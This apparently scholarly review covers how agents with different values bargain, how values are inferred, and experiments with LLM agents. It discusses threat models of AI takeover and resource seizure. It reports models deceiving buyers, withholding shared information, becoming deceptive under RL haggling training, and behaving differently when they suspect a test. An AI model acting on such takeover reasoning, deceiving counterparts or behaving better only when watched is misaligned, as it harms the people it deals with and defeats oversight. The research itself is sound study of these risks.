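Relying on limits has two problems. First, an agent with a limited want may have an unlimited use for protection. A collector who needs only 30 units for stamps might spend another 30 on guards and 30 more on copies in case of fire. Second, an agent can have several wants, and the one that is hardest to satisfy will eventually account for most of the resources it uses. Carlsmith describes an AI system that gets 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. Such a system has little to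 gain from a risky takeover, as in the top row of the earlier table, but would still take the galaxies if nobody could stop it.

For the same reason, abundance alone doesn't protect anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a machine whose goals can always use more resources could take the asteroids and the Earth as well. They are replying to writers who argued that powerful machines would leave us alone because there is so much more matter and energy elsewhere. Such a machine would spare the Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it yielded, which they think is unlikely. Each square meter of land gets on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about a hundred million joules.

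### Trading between value systems

Scarcity makes agents with different values rivals when they need the same things for different purposes. But even agents with unlimited wants can gain from a bargain if they care about different things. Say there are ten stars and ten planets. One agent needs energy and values each star at 3 and each planet at 1, while the other needs iron and values them the other way round. The whole lot is worth 40 to each agent, so a fight that each is equally likely to win is worth 20. If the first takes all the stars and the second all the planets, each gets 30. If both had wanted energy, they would have had nothing to trade.

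Tomasik's main example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to control a technology that will let the winner decide. Each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. If they are equally likely to win, each side has an expected value of 50.

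The ecologists care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60, which is better than a 50% chance of 100.

For a more precise version, he describes the best available deals with a curve. If the welfarists get A, the most the ecologists can get is

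D = 100 − A²/100

The curve bulges outward because the first concessions take little from the side that makes them. The ecologists lose only 4 when they give the welfarists 20. Tomasik uses John Nash's solution, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each could expect from fighting. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the product is (A − 20)(D − 80). In Tomasik's table of whole numbers, the product is largest at about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists, and the exact solution is 33.3 and 88.9. The table below also gives the results for other balances of power.

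| Welfarists' chance of winning | Expected from fighting: welfarists, ecologists | Nash's solution: welfarists, ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 80% | 80, 20 | 85, 28 |

Both sides gain in every row. The size of the gain depends on the curve, which Tomasik chose for illustration, so the numbers show how a bargain could work rather than how much real opponents would gain. If the two sides had completely opposed values, the curve would be a straight line, and they could gain only by avoiding the losses from fighting.

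Bargaining also requires people to accept substitutes. Tomasik points out that offering money for something sacred, such as a holy place, can make people less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to trade one sacred thing for another.

### Why bargains follow power

The welfarists do much better in the bottom row than in the top one, although their values and arguments are the same in both. No side will accept less than it could expect from fighting, so every possible bargain gives more to the side that is more likely to win. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way around it. Those who can't fight, such as the animals themselves, therefore get only what somebody with power wants for them.

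When one side is much stronger, a bargain may leave the other almost nothing. Suppose the weaker side holds 100 units, the stronger would win a fight for them with probability 90%, and fighting costs each side 10. The stronger side expects 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it won't settle for less. The weaker side expects 10 − 10 = 0 and will accept anything above that. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99.9% and its cost falls to 0.1, it will demand at least 99.8. Both sides still prefer some deal to war, but the weaker side has to hand over nearly everything it holds under threat of force.

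The weaker side does better if it can offer something the stronger side can't seize. If the two could produce another 30 units by working together, the stronger side would have a reason to keep its partner alive and willing. Some writers have hoped that intelligent machines would be ethical for this reason, since cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade only when trade brings them more than force would. They therefore think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as a machine isn't much more powerful than the whole human race.

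In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett gives a more hopeful example. The rest of the world is billions of times more powerful than any one selfish person and doesn't share that person's values. It could easily take everything they own, but laws, moral norms and respect for other people usually leave them free to live as they like on a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that AI systems would treat us the same way. This is good evidence that a difference in power doesn't have to end in seizure. But the people who uphold property laws also need those laws to protect them from each other, and most of them care at least slightly about their neighbors, while AI systems might have neither reason to protect us.

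### Values that care only for growth

If the outcomes of bargains depend on power, we also need to know whether some values help their holders gain it. Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from 2025, takes up this question. One reassuring view, which Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that good values are no handicap. Someone who wants happy people can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximizer would, and start behaving differently only when it is time to use them.

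Carlsmith's main counterexample is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would seem absurd to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips. But if this let the agent's territory grow by an extra 1% in every round, after 500 rounds it would have about 145 times as much territory as a rival that started level with it.

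In most wasteful races, the competitors could in principle agree to slow down, because they would all prefer to do so together. Two paperclip maximizers could agree not to burn galaxies. Locusts, which like burning galaxies, would refuse and would accept only more growth in exchange. Carlsmith describes other ways values could put an agent at a disadvantage. An honest agent won't lie to win, one that protects fragile humans has to defend a vulnerability, and one that stops to think about what is right may fall behind.

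Carlsmith considers stopping anyone from creating such agents, or preventing them from growing, but finds this frightening because it could take an enormous amount of central control. How much control we would need depends on whether defending territory is easier than attacking it. A commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. Nobody has any experience of it, so even careful estimates are mostly guesses.

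### Why bargains fail

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war if there is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's answers to advanced AI systems. Three causes of conflict matter most, and we can show each with two countries that dispute 100 units of territory and would each lose 10 by fighting.

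The first cause is private information. Country A doesn't know whether country B is weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20 from war and a strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60. If A offers 60, B will accept either way and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B will accept and A keeps 80, but a strong B will fight and A can expect only 30 − 10 = 20. If A thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50 to A, which is more than 40. So A makes the low offer, and half the time this leads to a war that both would have avoided if A had known B's strength. A strong B can't prevent this just by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. It might be able to prove its strength by displaying a secret weapon, but then A could learn how to defeat the weapon.

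A second cause of fighting is that neither side can make a binding promise. Say A and B want a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but B is growing, and A's chance will fall to 20% next year. If A fights now, it expects 60 − 10 = 50, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer a permanent split of 55 for A and 45 for B. But next year B could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 30. A knows this and attacks now. The same problem undermines a coin toss over an indivisible holy site, since the loser may decide to fight anyway.

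The third cause is incompatible demands. Before they meet, each country publicly commits itself to accepting no less than 60 units, hoping that the other will back down. The demands add up to 120, so they fight. Neither was hiding its strength, and their ability to make binding promises caused the fight.

Advanced AI systems might be better than people at avoiding the first two causes. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons this might not be enough. A system that takes the time to make itself transparent could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a war before they can inspect one another. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too hard to verify.

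Better commitments also don't prevent incompatible demands. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, explains that two AI systems could solve a prisoner's dilemma by each committing to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. But they could also lock themselves into demands that can't both be met. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that making each system faithful to its own developers doesn't remove this danger, because two faithful representatives can still fail to reach a deal.

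Bargains between people and AI systems may be harder still. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely in such bargains, because we find it difficult to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work, and because they analyze information differently from us. The problem is worse when a system is hidden: *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that a nuclear explosion in a populated area is impossible to miss, whereas an AI system could go unnoticed inside a country's radar network long before it did anything.

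In all these cases, both sides would prefer some deal to fighting. This may not be true if one agent enjoys the other's losses. Clifton thinks such pure spite is unlikely, but even mild spite makes an agent less averse to fighting, which leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

### Dealing with someone else's idea of fairness

Two agents can make incompatible demands without either being greedy, because each may want only what is fair and they may disagree about what that is. If you always give in to the other agent's idea of fairness, you encourage everyone you meet to adopt one that favors them, but refusing every time gets you nothing from anyone who honestly disagrees with you.

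Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a rule for this situation in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). You may accept less than you think is fair, but only if the other agent also gets less than it would from the deal you think is fair. The other agent then gains nothing by demanding more.

Yudkowsky's example is four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation gives each player 3 points, joint defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The players can read each other's programs, so each knows which deals the other would accept. The first player thinks both should cooperate in every round, for 12 points each. The second thinks this favors the first, and that 11 for the first and 13 for the second would be fair.

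| Deal | You | Other player | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your idea of fairness | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| The other player's idea of fairness | 11 | 13 | No, because demanding more has paid off |
| A worse deal for both | 10 | 11 | Yes, because demanding more has cost them 1 |
| They defect once while you always cooperate | 9 | 14 | No |
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 | Only if nothing else works |

Turning down 11 to take 10 makes sense as a policy, even though it loses a point in this game, because players who can predict your answer have no reason to inflate their claims. Both players also get more than the 8 they would have had if each had insisted on their own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests preparing a list of such deals, each slightly worse for both sides than the last, and stopping well before the point where nobody gains anything.

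If there is no suitable worse deal, you can get the same effect by sometimes refusing. Suppose you and another agent have 100 units to divide, you think 50 each is fair, and the other demands 60. If you accept four times out of five, the other can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is less than the 50 they would get by proposing an even split. You can expect 0.8 × 40 = 32, whereas you would get nothing if you always refused. For a demand of 90, you would have to refuse nearly half the time. By this rule, if $6 is a fair price for the cup at the well, the thirsty walker should accept the $9 offer less than 4/7 of the time, which would discourage overcharging but leave some walkers without water.

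A commenter called Stuart proposed a less wasteful rule, in which each player gets what the other thinks they deserve. In the example, you would get 11 and the other player 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the other player gets 12 whatever they say about your share, so a slightly spiteful player would say that you deserve only 8. Yudkowsky's penalty gives even a slightly spiteful player a reason to be fair. Another commenter worked out that if both players use Yudkowsky's rule and choose optimal penalties, the penalties shrink towards zero and the result approaches Stuart's.

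The rule doesn't define fairness. Yudkowsky assumes that each player already has an idea of what is fair, and admits that there is no standard way to split utilities equally. Punishment can also fail when the other player has alternatives. If you punish a greedy buyer of paperclips by selling them only half as many, they can buy the rest from another seller and lose nothing. You also have to know what each deal is worth to the other agent by its own values, and an agent that exaggerates its idea of fairness has just as much reason to lie about what a deal is worth to it.

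## Whether an agent's values can be known well enough

Every test of compatibility so far starts from a description of what both agents want. Luo's model assumes that agents know one another's value systems, and Yudkowsky's rule works only if each player knows what a deal is worth to the other. In practice, somebody has to infer this from what people choose or say about themselves. Both can mislead, because one choice may fit several sets of values, and people can lie about what they want.

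### Learning values from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits the problem into learning what each value means in a particular setting and learning how much each agent cares about it.

A grounding function defines what each value means by giving every option a number for how far the option promotes that value. In the paper's example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly slower highway that uses much less fuel.

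| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability and still prefers the highway, because it saves a lot of fuel and takes only a little longer. But the weights can't be interpreted without the grounding. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability numbers would halve, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights would favor the city.

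The learning procedure has five steps:

1. People compare pairs of routes by one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. If A(r) is route r's number for that value, the comparison between r and r′ is recorded as y = e^A(r) / (e^A(r) + e^A(r′)), where 0.5 is a tie. The city route gets 0.57 against the highway for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability.
2. A neural network gives each route a number for each value, and the program adjusts the network until its numbers reproduce the comparisons. They may all be too high or too low by the same amount, but this doesn't affect which route comes out ahead.
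3. The program then turns to one agent's behavior and starts with a guess at the agent's weights.
4. It works out how an agent with those weights would drive, and how often it would use each road.
5. It compares this with how often the real agent uses each road, changes the weights to reduce the difference, and goes back to step 4.

The comparisons are needed because behavior alone doesn't reveal an agent's full ranking of its options. If a driver always takes route a when b and c are also open, we know that the driver likes a best, but not whether the driver prefers b to c.

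The experimenters tried this on two groups of simulated agents. Firefighters had to balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). Drivers on a network of 714 Shanghai road segments cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. To check the learned meanings, the experimenters combined them with known weights and predicted which of two randomly chosen courses of action an agent would prefer. The predictions were right more than 98% of the time for the firefighters and 100% of the time for the drivers. When the program also had to learn the weights, its predictions were right more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and at least 95% of the time for the drivers.

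These results are impressive, but the conditions were very favorable. The simulated agents actually chose by weighted sums, and the program had thousands of comparisons to learn from. It also had access to each agent's complete policy (what the agent would do in every situation) when learning the weights, whereas a real observer would see only a sample of trips.

Even so, the program got some of the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimates still reproduced the driver's routes, because the faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so watching the driver for longer on the same roads wouldn't correct the estimates.

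The error matters as soon as the roads change. Suppose the city diverts this driver onto a new road that scores 4 points higher on sustainability and 1 point lower on efficiency. The driver gains 4 × 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.15 by the estimated weights but loses 0.67 by the true ones. A compatibility test that relied on the estimates would approve the diversion.

### Real passengers are harder to predict

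Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied a similar method to 388 Swiss train passengers, who had each said nine times which of two routes they preferred. A single set of weights for everyone fitted 80.7% of the answers. Dividing the passengers into three groups raised this to 84.5%. About 262 people cared mainly about comfort, 88 mainly about time, and 38 mainly about cost.

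An accuracy of 84.5% is a real improvement on tossing a coin, which would match about half the answers. But a compatibility test needs correct predictions about two people. If each prediction is right 84.5% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be right only about 71% of the time.

The groups do seem to reflect something real. The program had no data on why anyone was traveling, yet 23% of the group that cared about time were on business trips, compared with 9% of all passengers. This also suggests that the weights may depend on the trip rather than the person. Someone who takes a more expensive, faster train when their company is paying may well take the cheap one when they pay for themselves.

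A program can also fit people's choices well by adjusting what a value means. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases a route was better in only one of these ways, and they let the program determine which route counted as more comfortable. When the program had to use one set of weights for everyone, it put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that it had classified routes in the unclear cases to match choices that people might have made for reasons other than comfort.

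*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with simulated agents, also found that the meanings of values can be harder to learn than preferences. In a driving simulation, the program matched 90.8% of the agents' overall preferences but only 74.8% of their judgments about comfort.

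All three papers assume that people in a society roughly agree about what each value means. That assumption is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, but two housemates who both value fairness may disagree about whether it means equal work or a balance of give and take. A program that learned one shared meaning would misrepresent what at least one of them means by fairness.

### Different motives for the same behavior

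Suppose a seller always gives refunds for cracked cups. The seller may care about the customers, want good reviews, or do it out of habit. We can't tell which while the shop is doing well. In the week before it closes for good, reviews no longer matter, and a seller who only wanted good reviews has no reason to give another refund. Years of refunds are therefore weak evidence about whether the seller will refund the last customer.

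Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose a way to separate such motives in AI agents. An experimenter changes the agents' incentives or information so that different motives lead to different choices. They describe four designs:

| What the experimenter does | What the result means |
|---|---|
| Changes whether cooperation can pay off later, but nothing about the partner | If behavior changes, self-interest plays a part |
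| Lets the agent give its partner something pleasant that has little practical use | Generosity is stronger evidence of caring than a gift of money would be |
| Describes the partner differently, in a way that shouldn't affect what the agent stands to gain | If behavior changes, caring plays a part; if not, we learn nothing |
| Describes the partner differently, in a way that should affect what the agent stands to gain | If behavior stays the same, self-interest probably isn't the reason; if it changes, we can't tell why |

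They tested these designs in a simulated world where language models do tasks for credits and pay 10 credits per round for upkeep. A model whose balance falls below zero is shut down. Each model chooses between packages of tasks that pay different amounts to it and to another model.

In the first design, the experimenters compare a private version with a public one. They tell the model in the private version that its partner won't find out what it chose, and in the public version that future partners will see a record of its choices. They describe the current partner the same way in both.

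Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives up credits to help its partner in 30 out of 100 private choices and 70 out of 100 public ones. If publicity doesn't change how much the model cares about its partner, the extra 40 must come from the hope of a good reputation or future favors. The other 30 could come from caring or from habit. They could also come from self-interest that doesn't need an audience, since a partner with similar goals might spend the credits on something the model wants.

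Perrault and Wilder also described a partner that spends its spare credits on video games, which helps narrow this down. A model that gives less to this partner isn't acting purely from habit. When they compared private and public choices, two of the three models they tested gave more in public, while the third hardly changed.

The weak point is the assumption that publicity affects only the model's prospects, since it might also make the model suspect a test. In a sample of answers from one model, GLM 5.3, 19% of the private answers and 27% of the public ones mentioned a test or simulation. If models behave better when they suspect a test, some of the extra generosity in public is unrelated to reputation. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several designs that depend on different assumptions. Reading a model's reasoning helps but isn't enough, because some clear changes in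 behavior barely showed up in the summaries of that reasoning.

### Trusting what agents say about their values

Asking agents what they value would be much easier. The trust model of Chhogyal and colleagues scores agents by subtracting opposed values from shared ones. It is meant for new situations, where past behavior is little help. For example, a customer who needs a carpenter picks the one who scores highest under this model.

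Suppose a customer has four values relevant to a job. One carpenter shares two of them and opposes a third, for a score of 1. A rival shares three and opposes none, for a score of 3. If the customer relies on what the carpenters say, the first can score 2 by keeping quiet about the opposed value, or score 4 and get the job by claiming to share all four. Once every carpenter has learned to claim all four, they all score 4 and the customer might as well pick one at random.

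Chhogyal and colleagues assume that the customer can see the carpenter's values. They admit that this is a strong assumption and suggest using the customer's beliefs about those values instead. But a dishonest carpenter would try to change those beliefs, and they don't discuss lying.

A lie can also mislead the customer about people they never meet. Suppose the customer values sturdiness, low cost, bright colors and safe paint, and the carpenter claims to share all four values but cares only about sturdiness and low cost. The carpenter has to hire either a painter who values low cost or one who values bright colors and safe paint. In the "cautious" version of the model, the carpenter counts only values that all three people share, so the first painter wins by 1 to 0. The customer, believing the carpenter's claim, expects the second painter to win by 2 to 1.

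Economists have studied rules that remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. A simple example is to draw a participant at random and do what that person says they want. A lie can then only hurt the liar, because each report matters only if its author is drawn. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose reported preferences shape what a system produces in the long run, and proves that neither can do better by lying, whatever the other reports.

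These rules work because people with different preferences want different outcomes. The carpenters all want the job, so any statement that would win it for an honest carpenter would also win it for a dishonest one. The customer needs evidence harder for a dishonest carpenter to provide, such as a guarantee or a visit to a previous customer's house.

### Assuming the worst

Luo's fallback is to prepare for every value system the agents might have. The designer then treats an action as a risk if any pair of those value systems would make it opportunistic. This is safe as long as the designer's list of possible value systems includes the true ones, but it can raise many false alarms.

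Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 proposals to sell a cup. One cup in ten is cracked, one seller in five puts money before reputation, and half of the buyers want to drink from the cup. These facts are independent, and only the sellers know which cups are cracked. A sale is a swindle only if a seller who puts money first sells a cracked cup to a buyer who wants to drink from it, which happens in 10,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 100 cases. The table shows how many warnings the marketplace would get, and how much it would pay per swindle caught if it spent $5 checking each warning.

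| What the marketplace knows | Warnings | False alarms | Cost per swindle caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these facts about a particular sale | 10,000 | 9,900 | $500 |
| What each buyer wants | 5,000 | 4,900 | $250 |
| Which cups are cracked | 1,000 | 900 | $50 |
| What each buyer wants and which cups are cracked | 500 | 400 | $25 |
| All of this and what each seller values | 100 | 0 | $5 |

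If a cup costs $30, the checks are worth paying for only in the last two rows, and only if the marketplace can get the other information cheaply. Buyers are better to ask than sellers, because a swindler will always claim to care about reputation, while a drinker has little reason to hide what the cup is for. Still, some buyers who want an ornament might pretend to be drinkers, hoping for a discount if the check finds a crack.

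The problem gets worse if the marketplace considers every possible ranking of each agent's values. If a sale promotes even one of the seller's values, the seller gains under some ranking, and if it demotes even one of the buyer's, the buyer loses under some ranking. Every purchase demotes the buyer's value "still has the price of the cup", so the marketplace would flag every profitable sale, including sales of sound cups that both parties understand, unless it also checked what each of them knew.

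A little evidence from behavior can help a lot. A buyer whose three values are "has a pretty cup", "has no broken cup" and "still has the price of the cup" could rank them in six ways. If the buyer agrees to buy a cup they believe is sound, they must care more about having a pretty cup than about keeping the money, which leaves three rankings. Under all three, the buyer gains if the cup is sound, so the false alarms about sound cups disappear. If the cup is cracked, the buyer loses under only one of the three, the one with "has no broken cup" at the top.

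Shortening the list too much creates the opposite danger. If the marketplace assumes that everyone who asks for an ornament cares only about looks, it will approve selling a cracked cup to someone who plans to keep fresh flowers in it.

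## Whether values predict how AI agents treat one another

Knowing what agents value helps prevent exploitation only if we can use it to predict what they will do. Experimenters can test whether values predict behavior in language-model agents by changing only the value written into each agent's instructions and observing how the agents treat one another. The values in these experiments are therefore mostly instructions, such as "maximize your own payoff". An agent may also have habits from its training that nobody wrote down.

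### Sellers who know more than their buyers

The closest test of the cracked cup case concerns services such as car repair, where the customer can't tell how serious the fault is. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. The sellers compete by posting prices, and a buyer who stays away gets 1.6.

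Suppose a buyer with a big problem pays 5. If the seller gives the thorough treatment, the seller loses 1 and the buyer gains 5. If the seller gives the cheap treatment, the seller gains 3 and the buyer loses 5. The buyer doesn't know they are getting the cheap treatment, so giving it is opportunism by Luo's definition. By Luo's Theorem 1, it is also the only rational choice for a seller who cares only about profit. A seller who cares about the total payoff should choose the thorough treatment, because the total is then 4 instead of −2.

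Erlei and Meub gave the sellers one of three objectives or none, and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version. The table covers the markets where buyers couldn't recognize sellers from earlier rounds and no rule restricted the sellers. The last row comes from an older laboratory experiment that used people in almost the same set-up.

| Sellers' objective | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Seller's profit per round | Buyer's profit per round |
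|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| Their own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Fairness between seller and buyer | 1.7% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| The total payoff | 6.4% | −0.82 | 6.23 |
| People in the laboratory | 73% | 2.36 | 1.21 |

Both predictions were almost exactly right. But the seller's whole objective was stated in one sentence of its prompt, so this is mainly evidence that GPT-5.1 follows instructions. The first row may matter more in practice, because sellers given no objective cheated as reliably as selfish ones. A designer who leaves out the values therefore doesn't get a neutral seller.

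Honesty also cost sellers money. Buyers chose mainly by price, which drove prices below the cost of the thorough treatment. Sellers who cared about the total payoff lost money on average, so a real business would not keep them running for long.

Selfish sellers could also cheat by giving a buyer with a small problem the cheap treatment and charging for the thorough one. At a price of 5 this buyer still gains 5, so the sale is compatible in Luo's sense, even though the buyer has paid for work that nobody did. When Erlei and Meub made sellers in single-round markets legally responsible for solving the problem, selfish sellers could no longer leave it unsolved, which made the sales compatible, but they kept overcharging.

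When sellers were selfish, letting buyers recognize them cut the four buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, which is about half of what the buyers would have made by staying at home. With sellers who had no objective, recognition raised the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. The buyers had the information they needed to avoid cheats, but they kept returning to them whenever the price was low enough.

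### Making dishonesty cost more

If selfish sellers cheat for profit, changing the profit should change how often they cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers. A seller makes $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality, which costs the buyer $4.

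In one version of the market, public ratings were the only check on sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by paying $1 to prove the claim false. A seller who cheats and loses the deposit ends up with $6 − $8 = −$2, and the buyer with −$4 + $8 − $1 = $3. If we count the sale and the challenge as a single action, the seller loses and the buyer gains, so their values are now compatible for that action.

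If a cheated buyer makes a challenge with probability q, cheating with a deposit earns the seller an average of 6 − 8q dollars. This is less than the $4 from selling honestly whenever q is above ¼, so buyers don't need to challenge every bad product for the deposit to work.

Over five runs of each version, the deposits reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. The share of counterfeits fell from about 13% to 3%, and both buyers and sellers made more money. So incentives correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not the amount of cheating. With ratings alone, sellers could earn more from any single sale by lying, yet 87% of sales were honest.

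Concern for future sales probably explains some of this honesty. When the experimenters asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them said they intended to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad reputation would no longer matter. But another result is hard to explain by payoffs. Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about debts, rising fees or a price war, expecting financial pressure to encourage fraud. With these messages, the ratings-only market had between 7 and 10 counterfeits per run, compared with 45.8 without them. The pressured sellers could also talk to one another, so we can't tell whether the pressure or the conversation caused the drop.

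Incentives during training may have a more lasting effect than incentives in a particular market. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) examines language models that haggle over goods such as a bag of rice. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller would have accepted $1.29 but presented $1.95, a markup of 51%, as a fair price. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to get better deals, the models became deceptive under several training set-ups, without anyone having to give them dishonesty as a value.

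### Communities with and without benevolence

Values may affect a community in less direct ways than they affect a single sale, where the victim is clear. In *Human Values Matter*, 25 GPT-4o agents choose each day which of three factories to work in, and the workers at each factory divide its output equally. An agent that can't cover its daily needs dies. Agents can also talk, give resources away or attack each other. The experimenters told agents to hold or reject one of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power or tradition.

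When every agent rejected benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. The experimenters also estimated the gap between the population at which each kind of community normally settled and the population below which it tended to die out. The gap was 19 agents in communities with no assigned value and about 5 in those without benevolence. Outcomes shifted sharply once about a quarter of the agents rejected benevolence, so the average values of a community may be a poor guide to how it will fare.

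The prediction that benevolent agents treat each other better therefore did well. Other results were harder to guess from the names of the values. Telling agents to value power was strongly correlated with betrayal (0.87), but also with cooperation (0.67), which makes sense if agents need allies to attack somebody else. Tradition correlated with cooperation (0.93), yet communities that rejected tradition kept larger populations. Benevolence was associated with flattery.

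Agents in this world need help to survive, so benevolence might matter less where food is plentiful. A second language model, GPT-5, classified actions as betrayal or cooperation, and it may share some of GPT-4o's assumptions. An instruction to reject benevolence might also change other values, so benevolence alone may not have caused the difference.

### When helping is free

Good behavior should be easiest to predict when all agents have the same goal and lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game like this, played by ten copies of the same model. The agents hold different pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that need four pieces apiece. They can ask each other for pieces and send them for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

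Sending a piece and refusing to send it both pass Luo's test, so our reason to expect help comes from the shared goal rather than the test. The experiment checks this prediction.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared them with a simple program that always asks, sends and submits at the right time. The program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out what was going wrong, they also automated either the requests or the replies. When the requests are automated, the agents only have to reply, so a poor result suggests that they are holding information back. When the replies are automated, a poor result suggests that the agents don't ask for the right pieces or don't submit finished work. The table gives five of the models' scores as a share of the program's.

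| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The last three models could do the work almost perfectly once they received information, but they often failed to share it with others. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these agents chose to withhold it, citing the agents' private reasoning, in which they sometimes describe withholding as a strategy.

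That conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini. In the ordinary game, o3-mini sent truthful replies equal in number to 95% of the requests it received, and it completed three times as many tasks as it did when requests were automatic. If o3-mini were unwilling to help, it should not have done better when its partners had to make their own requests. Perhaps it had trouble handling so many automatic requests. Even so, something other than a conflict of interests kept these groups from reaching a goal that every member shared.

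A small bonus for each truthful reply helped the models that had withheld information despite a shared goal, while step-by-step advice helped those that were bad at the work. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study tested only eight models, so the lack of a clear link between general ability and cooperation is weak evidence that no link exists.

### Agents that neglect their own interests

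Some agents go too far in the other direction. In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, five small open models lose energy with every word they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates energy to it. The experimenters told the agents either to maximize their own energy or to maximize the group's total, and ran each version five times, with 30 rounds per run.

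No agent donated under the selfish goal. Under the group goal, the most generous agent, a copy of Gemma 4, spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in two of the five runs, though it had never shut down under the selfish goal. Like other gifts, these donations pass Luo's test even if the giver loses. Whether the giver loses depends on which value takes priority, since the instructions asked agents both to survive and to increase the group's energy.

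The gifts were also a poor way to increase the group's energy. Most went to the two largest models, and the group lost more than half of the energy those models used. The largest earned back an average of only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, and the second largest 0.45. One could correctly predict from the group goal that agents would help one another, but the way they helped probably worked against that goal. When the experimenters removed the extra charge for large models, no agents shut down and the donations stopped, so the agents seem to have been trying to rescue each other rather than share equally.

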